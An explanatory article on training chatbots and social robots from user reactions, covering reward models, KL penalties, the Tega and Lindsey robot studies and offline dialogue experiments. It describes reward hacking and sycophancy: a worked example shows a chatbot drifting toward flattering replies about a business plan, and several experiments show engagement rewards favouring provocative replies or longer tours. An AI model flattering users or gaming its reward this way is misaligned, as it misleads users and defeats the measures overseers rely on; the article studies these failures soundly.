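# Reinforcement learning from user feedback in chatbots and social robots

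## How a user's reaction becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from user feedback trains chatbots and social robots on the reactions of the people who use them. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever earned it more. In chess, the reward can be calculated from the rules of the game, but conversation has no built-in score, so developers derive one from users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or heart emoji, a smile in front of a robot's camera, how long somebody keeps chatting, or whether they come back the next day.

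For chatbots, the method comes largely from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. In RLHF, people judge a language model's replies and the model trains on their judgments. Most of these people are annotators whom a company pays to judge by written guidelines. Researchers developed the idea separately for social robots, which have a body and interact with people through speech, gaze and gesture. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) surveys studies in which people train robots by pressing buttons, touching sensors or laughing.

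Developers want such a system to be good for its user, but they cannot measure that directly, so they optimise a measurable proxy reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes the reward in RLHF as at best a proxy. The reward stands in for user welfare, which is how well the user's life goes by measures such as wellbeing, sound decisions and what the person would endorse on reflection. Approval in the moment is evidence of welfare, and often good evidence, but the training procedure receives only the approval.

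### The loop, step by step

A chatbot or social robot chooses its next action using a rule called a policy. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible reply given the conversation so far. The reply the user sees is sampled from that distribution. In a social robot, the policy may be just a table of scores for a few jokes or gestures.

Akalin and Loutfi separate explicit feedback, which a person gives directly through an interface such as a button or a rating scale, from implicit feedback, which is spontaneous behaviour that the system has to interpret. Usage varies in borderline cases. They count spoken praise as implicit, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an account of training at Meta, classifies heart reactions as implicit too. A clearer test is whether the person meant to pass judgment.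 By that test, a thumbs-up, a heart, a star rating and a typed correction are explicit, while a smile, a long answer or a return the next day is implicit.

Explicit feedback is easy to interpret but hard to collect. Akalin and Loutfi report that people who train robots give less feedback as training goes on, because they get bored or tired, and that they tend to give more praise than criticism. Implicit feedback is plentiful and takes no effort from the user, but someone has to decide what it means. A user who talks to a chatbot for forty minutes may be enjoying the conversation or may be trying and failing to cancel a subscription. Two implicit measures that companies track are engagement, which is how often and how much people use a system, and retention, which is the share of users who are still active after a set time.

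The operator logs each reaction next to the reply that drew it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reports that the Chai chatbot app logged how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user asked for a different reply, and any star rating. It is harder to decide how to treat a lack of reaction. Han and colleagues count every reply without a heart as a negative example, although a user who liked the reply may not have bothered to press anything. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), about a conversational system for Amazon's Alexa, instead leaves out conversations that users did not score, and acknowledges in a footnote that this introduces a significant bias.

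Next the operator fits a reward model, a model that predicts how people will judge a reply and whose score then serves as the reward. Raw reactions would not go far enough. Users judge few replies (at Meta about one message in a thousand receives a heart), while a training run generates a flood of new replies that no user has ever seen, and each needs a score. Early reward models were small: the one in the Alexa system was a linear regression, fitted on 4,340 conversations, that predicted a user's score between 1 and 5 from 23 features such as the number of words in the user's last utterance. Today's are usually language models with a different final layer, one that outputs a number instead of text. If *s* is 1 when the user pressed thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the probability the model predicted, fitting means adjusting the model to make the following loss as small as possible over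 the whole log:

$$-\left[\,s\log p+(1-s)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

The loss is small when the model assigned high probability to the reactions that occurred. Many social robots skip this step and use the button press or detected smile directly as the reward.

The operator can use a reward model to improve the policy in several ways. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Chai's developers did this live, sending each user the highest-scoring reply without changing the chatbot's parameters. Han and colleagues instead train the policy on the highest-scoring of four replies, so that it gradually learns to produce such replies unaided. Other methods, including the widely used proximal policy optimisation, change the policy's parameters directly to make high-scoring replies more probable.

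Before the new policy replaces the old one, the operator can run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the two versions and compares their behaviour. If the new version does better, the operator releases it to everyone. Users' reactions to its replies are then logged for the next round of training.

Training on user reactions can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. A crude example would be a chatbot that ends every answer by asking for a thumbs-up. An A/B test offers partial protection, because a policy that only exploits errors in the reward model will perform poorly with real users. But asking for a thumbs-up may well get more of them from real users, and the chatbot would then score better in a test that counts them.

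### What the update maximises

An optimiser with no goal except a high score would push the policy towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate, including text unlike anything in the log. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the trained policy departs from the policy it started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the new policy gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the starting policy, or reference. Then

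$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

This is zero when the two policies agree, and large when the new one often gives replies that the old one would hardly ever have given. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard objective as expected reward minus β times this divergence:

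$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

averaged over the prompts in the training set. Here *r* is the reward model's score and β is a number that the developer sets. A large β holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small β gives it more room to chase reward. The penalty has two purposes, on their account. It keeps the policy among the kinds of reply on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

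The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A reply's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all replies, makes the probabilities add up to one. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* maximizes the objective. Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. Language model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Nobody can sum over all possible replies in practice, so real training only approximates this solution, but the solution still shows the direction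 and strength of training's effect.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan, and before training the policy is equally likely to give either of two replies. One is candid about the plan's main weakness and earns a thumbs-up with probability 0.6. The other flatters the user and earns a thumbs-up with probability 0.7. If the reward is the probability of a thumbs-up, training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply over the candid one by exp(0.1/β).

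| β | Odds, flattering to candid | Share of flattering replies | Overall thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 1 to 1 | 50% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% | 65.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 67.3% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 68.8% |

At β = 0.1, the flattering reply rises from half of all answers to about 73%, and at β = 0.05, to about 88%. The approval rate rises by less than four points, so someone who watched only the thumbs might not suspect that the chatbot had largely stopped criticising business plans. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

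The rewards affect the result only through their difference. Thumbs-up probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 would give the same shares, so it doesn't matter whether both replies are popular or both are disliked. The result also depends on the starting share. If the flattering reply had begun at 10%, training at β = 0.1 would have raised it only to 23%. Repeated rounds increase the effect. Lambert notes that the reference can be an earlier checkpoint from the same course of training. If a developer resets it to the newest policy after each round and users keep reacting the same way, the flattering reply rises from its original starting share to 88% after two rounds at β = 0.1 and 95% after three.

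Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, not the gap between them. With N = 4 and a reward model that ranks the two replies correctly, it picks a flattering reply whenever at least one of the four draws is flattering, which happens about 94% of the time. That figure would be the same if the thumbs-up probabilities were 0.600 and 0.601.

In this example, flattery spreads even though the reward model predicts users' reactions perfectly. A KL penalty is a remedy for inaccurate reward models. When an accurate model rewards the wrong behavior, the penalty only limits how far the policy shifts toward that behavior.

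### Users and annotators

An annotator might have judged the two replies the other way round, since written guidelines can say that candour counts. The form of the judgment differs as well. An annotator typically sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model then learns from pairs, usually on the assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, that the chance of reply 1 beating reply 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

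$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Users usually see one reply and press one button, so a reward model for thumbs ratings has to learn from single replies, as Lambert (2025) observes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He finds this unusual but sees no reason why it should be impossible. One drawback is that the prompt can affect the ratings. Replies to cheerful messages may get more thumbs up than replies to complaints, whatever their quality. Comparing replies to the same prompt avoids this problem.

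Han and colleagues argue for learning from users because annotation guidelines record what researchers think a good reply is, and miss the goals, circumstances and values of the people who talk to the system. Annotation is also expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, and he considers it an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values. However, Han and colleagues describe user feedback as sparse, often only a yes or no, and occasionally adversarial. Users may also be less able to spot a false claim, since they generally asked because they did not know the answer, while an annotator has time to check.

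Another question is whether the person who judges a reply also wrote the prompt. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls this "important and understudied" in a remark that Lambert quotes. He suggests that sycophancy probably results when one person does both, especially when that person is the user. He does not explain why there, but a likely reason is that a prompt carries its writer's beliefs and hopes, so a reply that affirms them flatters a judge who wrote the prompt but not a stranger who has no stake in them.

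This is a conjecture, and a stranger who judges the replies may misread what the writer wanted. Lambert also notes that a conversation of several turns has to continue in real time, which makes it hard to collect data from it unless the person writing the prompts also judges the replies. Hiring annotators doesn't necessarily separate the two roles. In an early interface at the AI company Anthropic, the annotator both held the conversation and chose between the replies.

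### How approval can part from welfare

A user's rating often reflects whether a response was good for them. If someone asks how to clear a paper jam and the printer now works, a thumbs-up correctly indicates that the answer helped. But ratings can fail to reflect the user's welfare in at least four ways, which require different remedies.

The most familiar problem is that users judge a reply before they know its consequences. For example, someone furious with their employer might ask for help with a resignation letter, get a very rude one, and give it five stars that evening. Eight months later, the letter causes trouble when a new employer asks for a reference. By then the rating has already been used to train the reward model, and users usually aren't asked to rate the reply again.

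Collecting the rating later does not help when the user is misinformed. A man who believes that antibiotics cure colds, for example, approves of a reply that tells him to press his doctor for some and marks down a reply that explains why they will not work. His cold clears up within the week, as it would have without antibiotics, but he credits the pills. A month later, he would give the same ratings with more confidence. He lacks medical knowledge that an annotator with a reference work might have supplied.

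Honest, well-informed ratings can also mislead, because few users rate and those who do are unrepresentative. Suppose a cooking assistant gets most of its ratings from hobbyists who enjoy long recipes with a story attached. A parent who has twenty minutes to make dinner scrolls past the story, finds the oven temperature, and closes the app without rating. Training on these ratings makes the recipes longer, and collecting ten times as many from the same hobbyists would not correct this.

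Finally, the system can change the user who does the rating. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her word a difficult message to her sister, and it does this well enough that she asks again. A year later it drafts nearly everything she sends to her family, and she no longer trusts herself to write without it. This is reliance, a user's dependence on a system for emotional support, judgment or decisions. Her ratings are high and sincere, but they have risen partly because she now needs the help more. The standard training objective doesn't account for this effect. In the usual RLHF setup, as Lambert describes it, prompts come from a fixed dataset and each episode ends after a single reply, which has no influence on what the person asks next. The effect can still enter the logged data, because each new round of training uses reactions from people whom earlier versions have already influenced.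 Having a careful annotator review her conversations one reply at a time wouldn't help either, because each message to her sister may be good on its own.

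## Social robots that learn from faces, voices and attention

Social robots often work with people who will not stop to press a rating button, such as preschool children or museum visitors. A camera can record their reactions within seconds, without interrupting them. Between 2016 and 2024, several research groups trained robots on such reactions. Most of these robots chose from a short list of actions, so their learning methods are simpler than those for chatbots and the effect of the reward is easier to follow.

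Akalin and Loutfi sort rewards in social robotics by whether they come from a person's feedback, from the robot's own internal state or from performance on a task. The developers of the tutoring robot Tega first used children's feedback, rewarding the robot based on their facial expressions, and later added a measure of what the children learned.

### Tega and the child's face

Tega is a furry robot the size of a teddy bear, with an animated face on a smartphone screen. The Personal Robots Group at the MIT Media Lab built it for long-term use with children. *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) reports a two-month trial in three preschool classrooms near Boston. Children aged three to five played a tablet game in which an animated toucan taught them Spanish words, while Tega sat across the table as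 a teammate. Fixed rules governed Tega's hints and praise. The learning algorithm controlled only an extra emotional response, which Tega gave whenever the child finished a task or ran out of time.

A second phone beside the robot ran Affdex, commercial software that estimates emotion from facial expressions. It produced a score *v* for valence, meaning how positive or negative the expression looked, from −100 to 100, and a score *e* for engagement, from 0 to 100. The reward combined them:

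$$r = 0.4\cdot\frac{v+100}{2}+0.6\,e$$

The fraction rescales valence to a range of 0 to 100, so one point of engagement adds as much reward as three points of raw valence.

Before each response, the robot classified the child's situation into one of 24 states. Each state combined the child's valence (negative, medium or positive), engagement (low or high), whether the child had touched the tablet in the past five seconds, and whether the last answer was right. The robot then chose among seven actions. Six were emotional displays, from an excited "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!" to a yawn and "I'm tired", and the seventh was to do nothing. A table held a value Q(s, a) for each of the 168 pairs of state and action, which estimated the total immediate and future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. The table's initial values made Tega mirror the child's mood but favour negative displays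 when the child was wrong or off task.

The algorithm that revised the table is SARSA, short for state, action, reward, state, action. After each step it makes this change:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

*s′* and *a′* are the next state and action. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The bracketed term is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate.

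Suppose a child has just answered correctly, looking neutral but engaged, and Tega responds with excitement, an action valued at 90 in the table. Affdex then measures a valence of 20, rescaled to 60, and an engagement of 70, so the reward is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66. Tega's next action has a value of 100. Gordon and colleagues do not report their discount factor, but with γ = 0.5 the new estimate for the excited response is 66 + 0.5 × 100 = 116, which is 26 above the old one. In the first session the learning rate α was 0.5, so the stored value rises to 103. By the fifth session α had fallen to 0.1, and the same experience would raise the value from 90 to only 92.6.

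Tega could not learn about actions it never tried, so it sometimes chose at random. The probability of a random choice was 75% in the first session, 50% in the second and 25% after that.

The main analysis covers 18 of the 34 children who took part. It excludes seven who completed fewer than three sessions and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the robot's spoken directions. Nine children had the learning robot, and nine had a robot that kept its starting table throughout. Between the first and last sessions, valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the other, a significant difference (p = 0.025).

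This evidence is weaker than it looks. The two groups did not differ significantly in valence in either the first or the last session, only in how much valence changed between those sessions. Gordon and colleagues also chose valence as the outcome after an analysis of the same recordings showed that the robot's gestures affected valence but hardly affected engagement. Affdex supplied both the reward and the outcome, so at best the robot raised part of the score it was training on. The children learned some Spanish, mostly the words the game repeated most often, but Gordon and colleagues do not compare word learning between the groups.

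The yawn was the only gesture followed by a significant change in engagement. In the ten seconds after it, engagement fell and valence rose, perhaps because the children found it funny. Engagement made up 60% of the reward, so Tega's gestures had little influence over much of the signal it learned from. Tega also learned almost nothing about how to respond to an unhappy child, when a good response would matter most. The software never detected a sustained negative mood in any child, so the values for those states barely changed.

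### Adding learning to the reward

In 2019 the same laboratory published a larger trial with a different reward. In *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, Park, Grover and colleagues recruited 67 bilingual or English-learning children aged four to six from three Boston-area schools. Over three months, 44 of the children met Tega once a week for six to eight sessions. Tega told a story from a library of 81 picture books, asked questions about it, and invited the child to retell it. A learned policy chose the books for 22 of these children, and Tega followed a fixed curriculum for the other 22. The remaining 23 children took the tests but never met the robot.

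Each sentence of a story counted as an action. There were six kinds, depending on whether the sentence contained a word new to the child and whether its grammar was below, at or above the child's level. The 20 states combined how the child had responded to Tega's questions with how expressive the child's face was. Expressiveness varies widely between children, so the researchers divided each child's range from the first session into quarters.

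The reward was half engagement and half learning. For engagement, a child who answered a question scored 25 to 100, depending on the quarter, and a child who did not answer scored between −100 and −25. For learning, the system looked for phrases in the retelling that matched the story. No match scored −100, and a match with familiar words and easy grammar scored 0. A new word or grammar at or above the child's level scored 50, and the two together scored 100. The formula has consequences that an engagement score alone would not have:

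| Child's response | Engagement | Learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very expressive, answers, retells no matching phrase | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Very expressive, answers, retells an easy phrase | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Barely expressive, answers, retells a phrase with a new word and harder grammar | 25 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Very expressive, does not answer, retells a phrase with a new word and harder grammar | −25 | 100 | 37.5 |

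If the reward measured only engagement, the robot would receive four times as much reward for a delighted child who remembers nothing as for a quiet child who learns a new word. Adding the learning score makes the reward for the quiet child larger. Park and colleagues included engagement so that the algorithm would not always pick the hardest book.

They used Q-learning, which is similar to SARSA but updates with the highest value available in the next state instead of the value of the next action taken. In the earlier example, if the best next action were worth 120 instead of 100, the new evidence would be 126 and the updated value would be 108.

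To test the result, the researchers inserted 25 unfamiliar words, such as "donned" and "clamor", into four books that every child in the two robot groups heard. The test showed four pictures per word, so guessing would produce a 75% error rate on average. Afterwards, the average error rate was 75% among children who had not met the robot, 61% with the fixed curriculum and 51% with the learned policy. The difference between the two robot groups was modest but statistically significant (p = 0.028).

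Unlike the 2016 valence result, this result comes from a test that was separate from the reward. It does not show how much the learning score contributed, because no group had a robot trained on engagement alone. The learned policy also represented every sentence relative to the child's current vocabulary and grammar. This advantage did not depend on reinforcement learning, so a simple rule that matched books to the child's level might have done as well.

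Neither study's table had converged by the end. In the 2019 study, the robot tried each action in each state fewer than four times per child on average. Averaged over all the sessions, two children's policies agreed on the best action only 21% of the time, which Park and colleagues take as evidence of personalization. But two policies that chose among six actions at random would agree about 17% of the time, so noise could account for much of the difference between the children's policies.

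### Learning what a reaction means

The researchers chose the weights in Tega's rewards by hand. Another approach is to fit a reward model. One of the best-known examples is TAMER, a framework by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in which a human trainer watches an agent and presses buttons for good and bad behaviour. The agent fits a model Ĥ(s, a) of the signal the trainer would give for each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction:

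$$a=\arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

The update has no term for later rewards, as in SARSA with γ set to zero. This is reasonable when the trainer already judges an action by its likely consequences, but less so when the signal is a passing facial expression.

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether facial expressions could replace key presses as feedback. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario while a camera recorded them. Only the key presses trained the agent live, because reading faces accurately in real time in a museum was too difficult. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from a visitor's face whether a key press had been positive or negative. In a simulation, an agent could learn from these predictions alone.

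The predictions were more accurate for visitors who had been told that their expressions would help train the agent, because they tended to exaggerate them. Expressions made to instruct a machine are explicit feedback, so this finding is a poor guide to the faces people make when they are not trying to teach. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Knox and co-workers made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. The trainers gave more feedback, but the agent ended up performing worse, so the amount of feedback would have been a misleading measure of success.

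In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted to use reactions from people who were not trying to teach. Seventeen observers watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so the researchers knew which outcomes the observers wanted. The observers knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the points from facial movements and head motion alone.

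The task was hard even for humans. Six of the researchers watched the recordings without being told what the objects meant and tried to rank the objects by value, and only one did significantly better than chance. The network beat chance on recordings it had not trained on, although they came from the same observers. In a live test with ten new observers, the taxi changed its driving in response to their faces, and in nine sessions it scored higher than a random policy would have. The network also transferred to videos of a robot arm sorting rubbish, where its ranking of eight attempts had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct order (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

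EMPATHIC depends on a training task in which the researchers already know the reward. Researchers can't pay a four-year-old according to how much Spanish she will later know, so a tutoring robot would have to use a mapping from facial reactions to rewards learned on another task and assume that it carries over. EMPATHIC's observers could also see every crash as it happened. A face can show how a person feels about an outcome they have noticed, but a child who hears a poor story doesn't know which word a better one would have taught her, so she can't react to missing it. Cui and colleagues also warn that the same method could be used to read people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent and make the messages more persuasive.

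### What a smile measures

Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Timing is also a difficulty, because people react after an event or in anticipation of it, sometimes for less than half a second. The observers in the taxi experiment had nothing else to look at, but at home or in a classroom, a smile may be a response to somebody across the room.

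Inferring emotion from video is itself unreliable. Gunes and Churamani (2023) point out in *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that developers train most facial expression software on cropped pictures from the internet, which leave out the situation in which the person made the face. When they and their colleagues applied such models to people doing office-like tasks, the models labelled concentration as surprise or negative valence. If a tutor with Tega's 2016 reward made that mistake, it would lose points whenever a child thought hard. Public datasets also contain relatively few children and older people, who are common users of social robots. Gordon and colleagues do not report checking Affdex against human judgments of the children in their trial.

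Park and colleagues found that children's faces were more expressive just before questions they tried to answer than before questions they ignored. This suggests the software was picking up something relevant. But the overall effect size was very small (0.095), and most of it came from the group with the learned policy.

Because facial expressions can be ambiguous, spoken responses may be a better source of feedback. *Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* compares the two in a robot that approaches customers like a waiter. The robot first learned from crowd workers' judgments about where a waiter should stand and how it should move. Twenty-one participants then tried this pre-trained version, a version that behaved randomly, and two that adapted to either their facial expressions or their spoken responses. They rated both adaptive versions as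 more enjoyable and sociable than the other two.

Gunes and Churamani, who describe the study as their own group's work, add that participants most liked the version that adapted to speech. They conclude that emotion alone is not enough for a robot with a task to do. For one of the ratings behind this conclusion, participants judged how well the robot understood and adapted to what they said, and a robot that learned only from faces was bound to do badly on it. Still, the preference makes sense, because a customer can say whether the robot waiter is too close or too slow, which a frown doesn't show.

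In 2024, Maroto-Gómez and Malfaz reported an experiment in which a robot learned people's preferences among activities from explicit feedback, from measures of how they used each activity, or from both. The robot learned preferences most accurately when it used both, but this made no difference to how engaged people were or how many activities they did. Researchers therefore could not have identified the most accurate method from engagement figures alone.

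Adaptation does not always help. Gunes and Churamani cite a study in which children learned no more about prime numbers from a robot tutor with social and adaptive behaviour than from one without it. In another study, a robot learned which encouraging remarks went with progress on logic puzzles and positive reactions, and gradually came to use one more than the others. People solved the puzzles more efficiently with a robot that kept varying its remarks, and they preferred it. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that an action that worked will keep working, but encouragement can become less effective with repetition.

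### A tour guide rewarded for attention

*Learning on the Job* (Del Duchetto and Hanheide, 2022) describes Lindsey, a robot that guides visitors around the archaeology gallery of a museum in Lincoln, England. Lindsey has far more users than any of these classroom trials had. In an earlier 103-day period, it gave more than 2,300 tours, but visitors completed only about 18% of them. The researchers wanted it to hold people's attention for longer.

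A neural network scored visitors' engagement from the camera of the robot Lindsey about once a second, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lindsey averaged the scores over each action, such as leading visitors to an exhibit or describing it, and sorted the average into low, medium or high. The reward was a random number from the matching third of the scale. The learning algorithm chose the order of the exhibits and whether to add a longer description, and it gave a bonus to options the robot had rarely tried.

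Over eight weeks of learning, from December 2021, the average number of exhibits per tour was 22.8% higher than before, and the rate of completed tours was over 30% higher. Both figures fell when the researchers restored the old policy for two weeks, so the gains are less likely to have come from visitors becoming more patient since the pandemic. But some of the gain may have come from no longer asking visitors whether they wanted to hear more about an exhibit, which had given them a natural moment to leave. Under the new policy, the robot made that decision for them.

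Detected engagement fell during the learning period. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suspect that face masks interfered with the measurement, which is plausible, but the reward may also have contributed. It was always positive, so every extra action added to the total, and the researchers acknowledge that this favours longer tours. If each stop were a single action, five stops at medium engagement would earn 2.5 on average, while two stops at high engagement would earn about 1.7. A policy could therefore increase its reward by keeping less interested visitors for longer.

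It is also unclear whose attention the score measures, or what that attention is directed at. In the researchers' example frames, a man looking at the robot's screen scores high, a man photographing the robot scores medium, and a girl looking elsewhere scores low. A visitor who turned away to look at the exhibit Lindsey was describing might well score low, even though a museum tour is meant to get visitors to look at the exhibits. The study measures how long people stayed, but not what they learned or whether they were glad they stayed.

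## Chatbots rewarded for sentiment and for longer conversations

Lindsey's reward favoured long tours as a side effect, but some chatbot developers have deliberately sought longer conversations. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe a companion chatbot that Microsoft released in 2014. They optimised it for the expected number of conversation turns per session. They wanted XiaoIce to satisfy people's needs for communication, affection and belonging, and by 2018 it had talked with over 660 million users. But a conversation can also run long because of an argument or a misunderstanding, so other researchers compared length with signals in what users wrote.

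### Training on a log of past conversations

Tega learned while children were using it. A chatbot that learns this way can pick up abusive language before its developers notice, as one that Microsoft had to delete in 2016 did. To avoid this, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). With this method, the system trains on a fixed log, so developers can test it before release. They trained more than 40 small dialogue models on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, put them on a website, and logged 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a model's reply.

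Most of the rewards were based on how the user responded, including positive sentiment, laughter (the number of times the user typed "ha"), the number of words typed and the length of the conversation. The chatbot also earned rewards for asking questions and for staying close in meaning to what the user had written. Because the log was fixed, the researchers could choose the rewards afterwards and train a separate chatbot on each.

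These chatbots wrote a reply one word at a time, so each action was a choice among 20,000 words. Their training was based on Q-learning, as in Tega's second trial, but with a neural network in place of the table. The update for each word includes the highest value that the network predicts for any next word, which makes learning from a fixed log unstable. Most words never followed a given sentence in the log, so the log has no direct data on their values. Some of the network's estimates are therefore too high, and taking the maximum favors those. If all 20,000 words were equally good and each estimate had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would be about 4 too high on average. That error then enters the estimate for the previous word, and so on back through the reply.

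A live chatbot that overrates a word would eventually use it, get a poor reaction and lower its estimate, but a fixed log provides no new reactions to correct the error. Plain Q-learning produced a chatbot that collected the reward for questions by asking one every turn, but failed to make conversation. It filled each reply to the maximum length and wrote phrases such as "where did you say to me?"

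The main remedy was a KL penalty for departing from the original language model. For each word, the penalty adds the logarithm of the probability the original model gives it. A word with a probability of one in ten loses 2.3 points, and a word with a probability of one in a million loses 13.8, so a very unlikely word needs a far higher predicted reward to be chosen. The researchers also ran the network several times with different parts randomly switched off and used the lowest estimate, which lowers the scores of words whose values are uncertain.

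Ninety crowd workers chatted with the resulting models and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The highest-rated version with the KL penalty wrote polite, cheerful sentences and scored 14.7 out of 35 in total, compared with 11.9 for plain Q-learning. But Jaques and colleagues found that people reacted more positively to the trained models than to the original language model without rating their quality any higher.

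The gap was clearer in a larger experiment, reported in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020). It used 45,179 pairs for training and recruited 80 new raters. The reaction score in the table combines signals such as sentiment and laughter, standardised so that 0 is average. Ψ-learning is a variant of Q-learning that replaces the maximum of the next values with a smoother combination of all of them.

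| Model | Quality (1–7) | Total rating (5–35) | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 2.65 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning | 1.30 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 2.23 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 1.98 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

The KL penalty repaired much of the damage done by Q-learning, but the chatbot that drew the warmest reactions still scored almost five points below the model it started from, with the largest drop in diversity. Jaques and colleagues suspect that training on so little data limited the chatbot to the few kinds of conversation that had scored well in the log. People may respond warmly to each compliment and still find the whole conversation tedious.

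The two experiments give only weak evidence about which signal is best. In 2019 the chatbot trained on sentiment had the highest total rating, 15.4, compared with 13.6 for conversation length and 13.0 for users' votes on individual replies, but the margins of error overlap. In 2020 the quality ratings for sentiment and votes were almost equal, at 2.60 and 2.53. Jaques and colleagues argue that implicit signals are more practical because people rarely vote, even when told to, and their evidence for this is stronger. They also compared 30 possible rewards with the votes they had. Conversation length was no higher for replies that users had voted up, so they left it out.

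### Joy, long answers and any answer at all

Meta later released a much larger log, of conversations between its research chatbot BlenderBot and members of the public. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used 3.1 million of BlenderBot's replies. For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the user's next message would meet a condition, such as having at least 20 words, given the conversation so far and a proposed reply. They then sampled 20 candidate replies to each message and chose the one the classifier scored highest (best-of-N sampling), which left BlenderBot itself unchanged.

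Crowd workers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 label 200 replies per signal for unwanted behaviour, after checking that its labels agreed with their own over 90% of the time. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| Condition on the user's next message | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
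|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | n/a | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

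Selecting replies by how likely the user was to answer at all worked worst. It produced 49 controversial replies out of 200, up from 34, and crowd workers liked the results no better than before. Pang and colleagues suggest that a provocative remark prompts the user to answer once more. The classifier also barely distinguished good replies from bad. It gave even BlenderBot's ordinary replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1, so tiny differences near the top determined which reply was selected.

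The result for long answers is harder to interpret. Crowd workers preferred these replies by the widest margin, although unfriendly ones rose from 18 to 25 out of 200. An increase of seven could easily be chance. If it is real, the researchers acknowledge one possible explanation, which is that a long answer can be a tirade.

Selecting for joy halved the number of controversial replies, from 34 to 17. Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy may prevent conversations about injustice or unfortunate events in a user's life, an effect the experiment did not measure. For example, someone who has just lost a parent is unlikely to answer anything with joy, and a chatbot selected for joyful answers would tend to change the subject.

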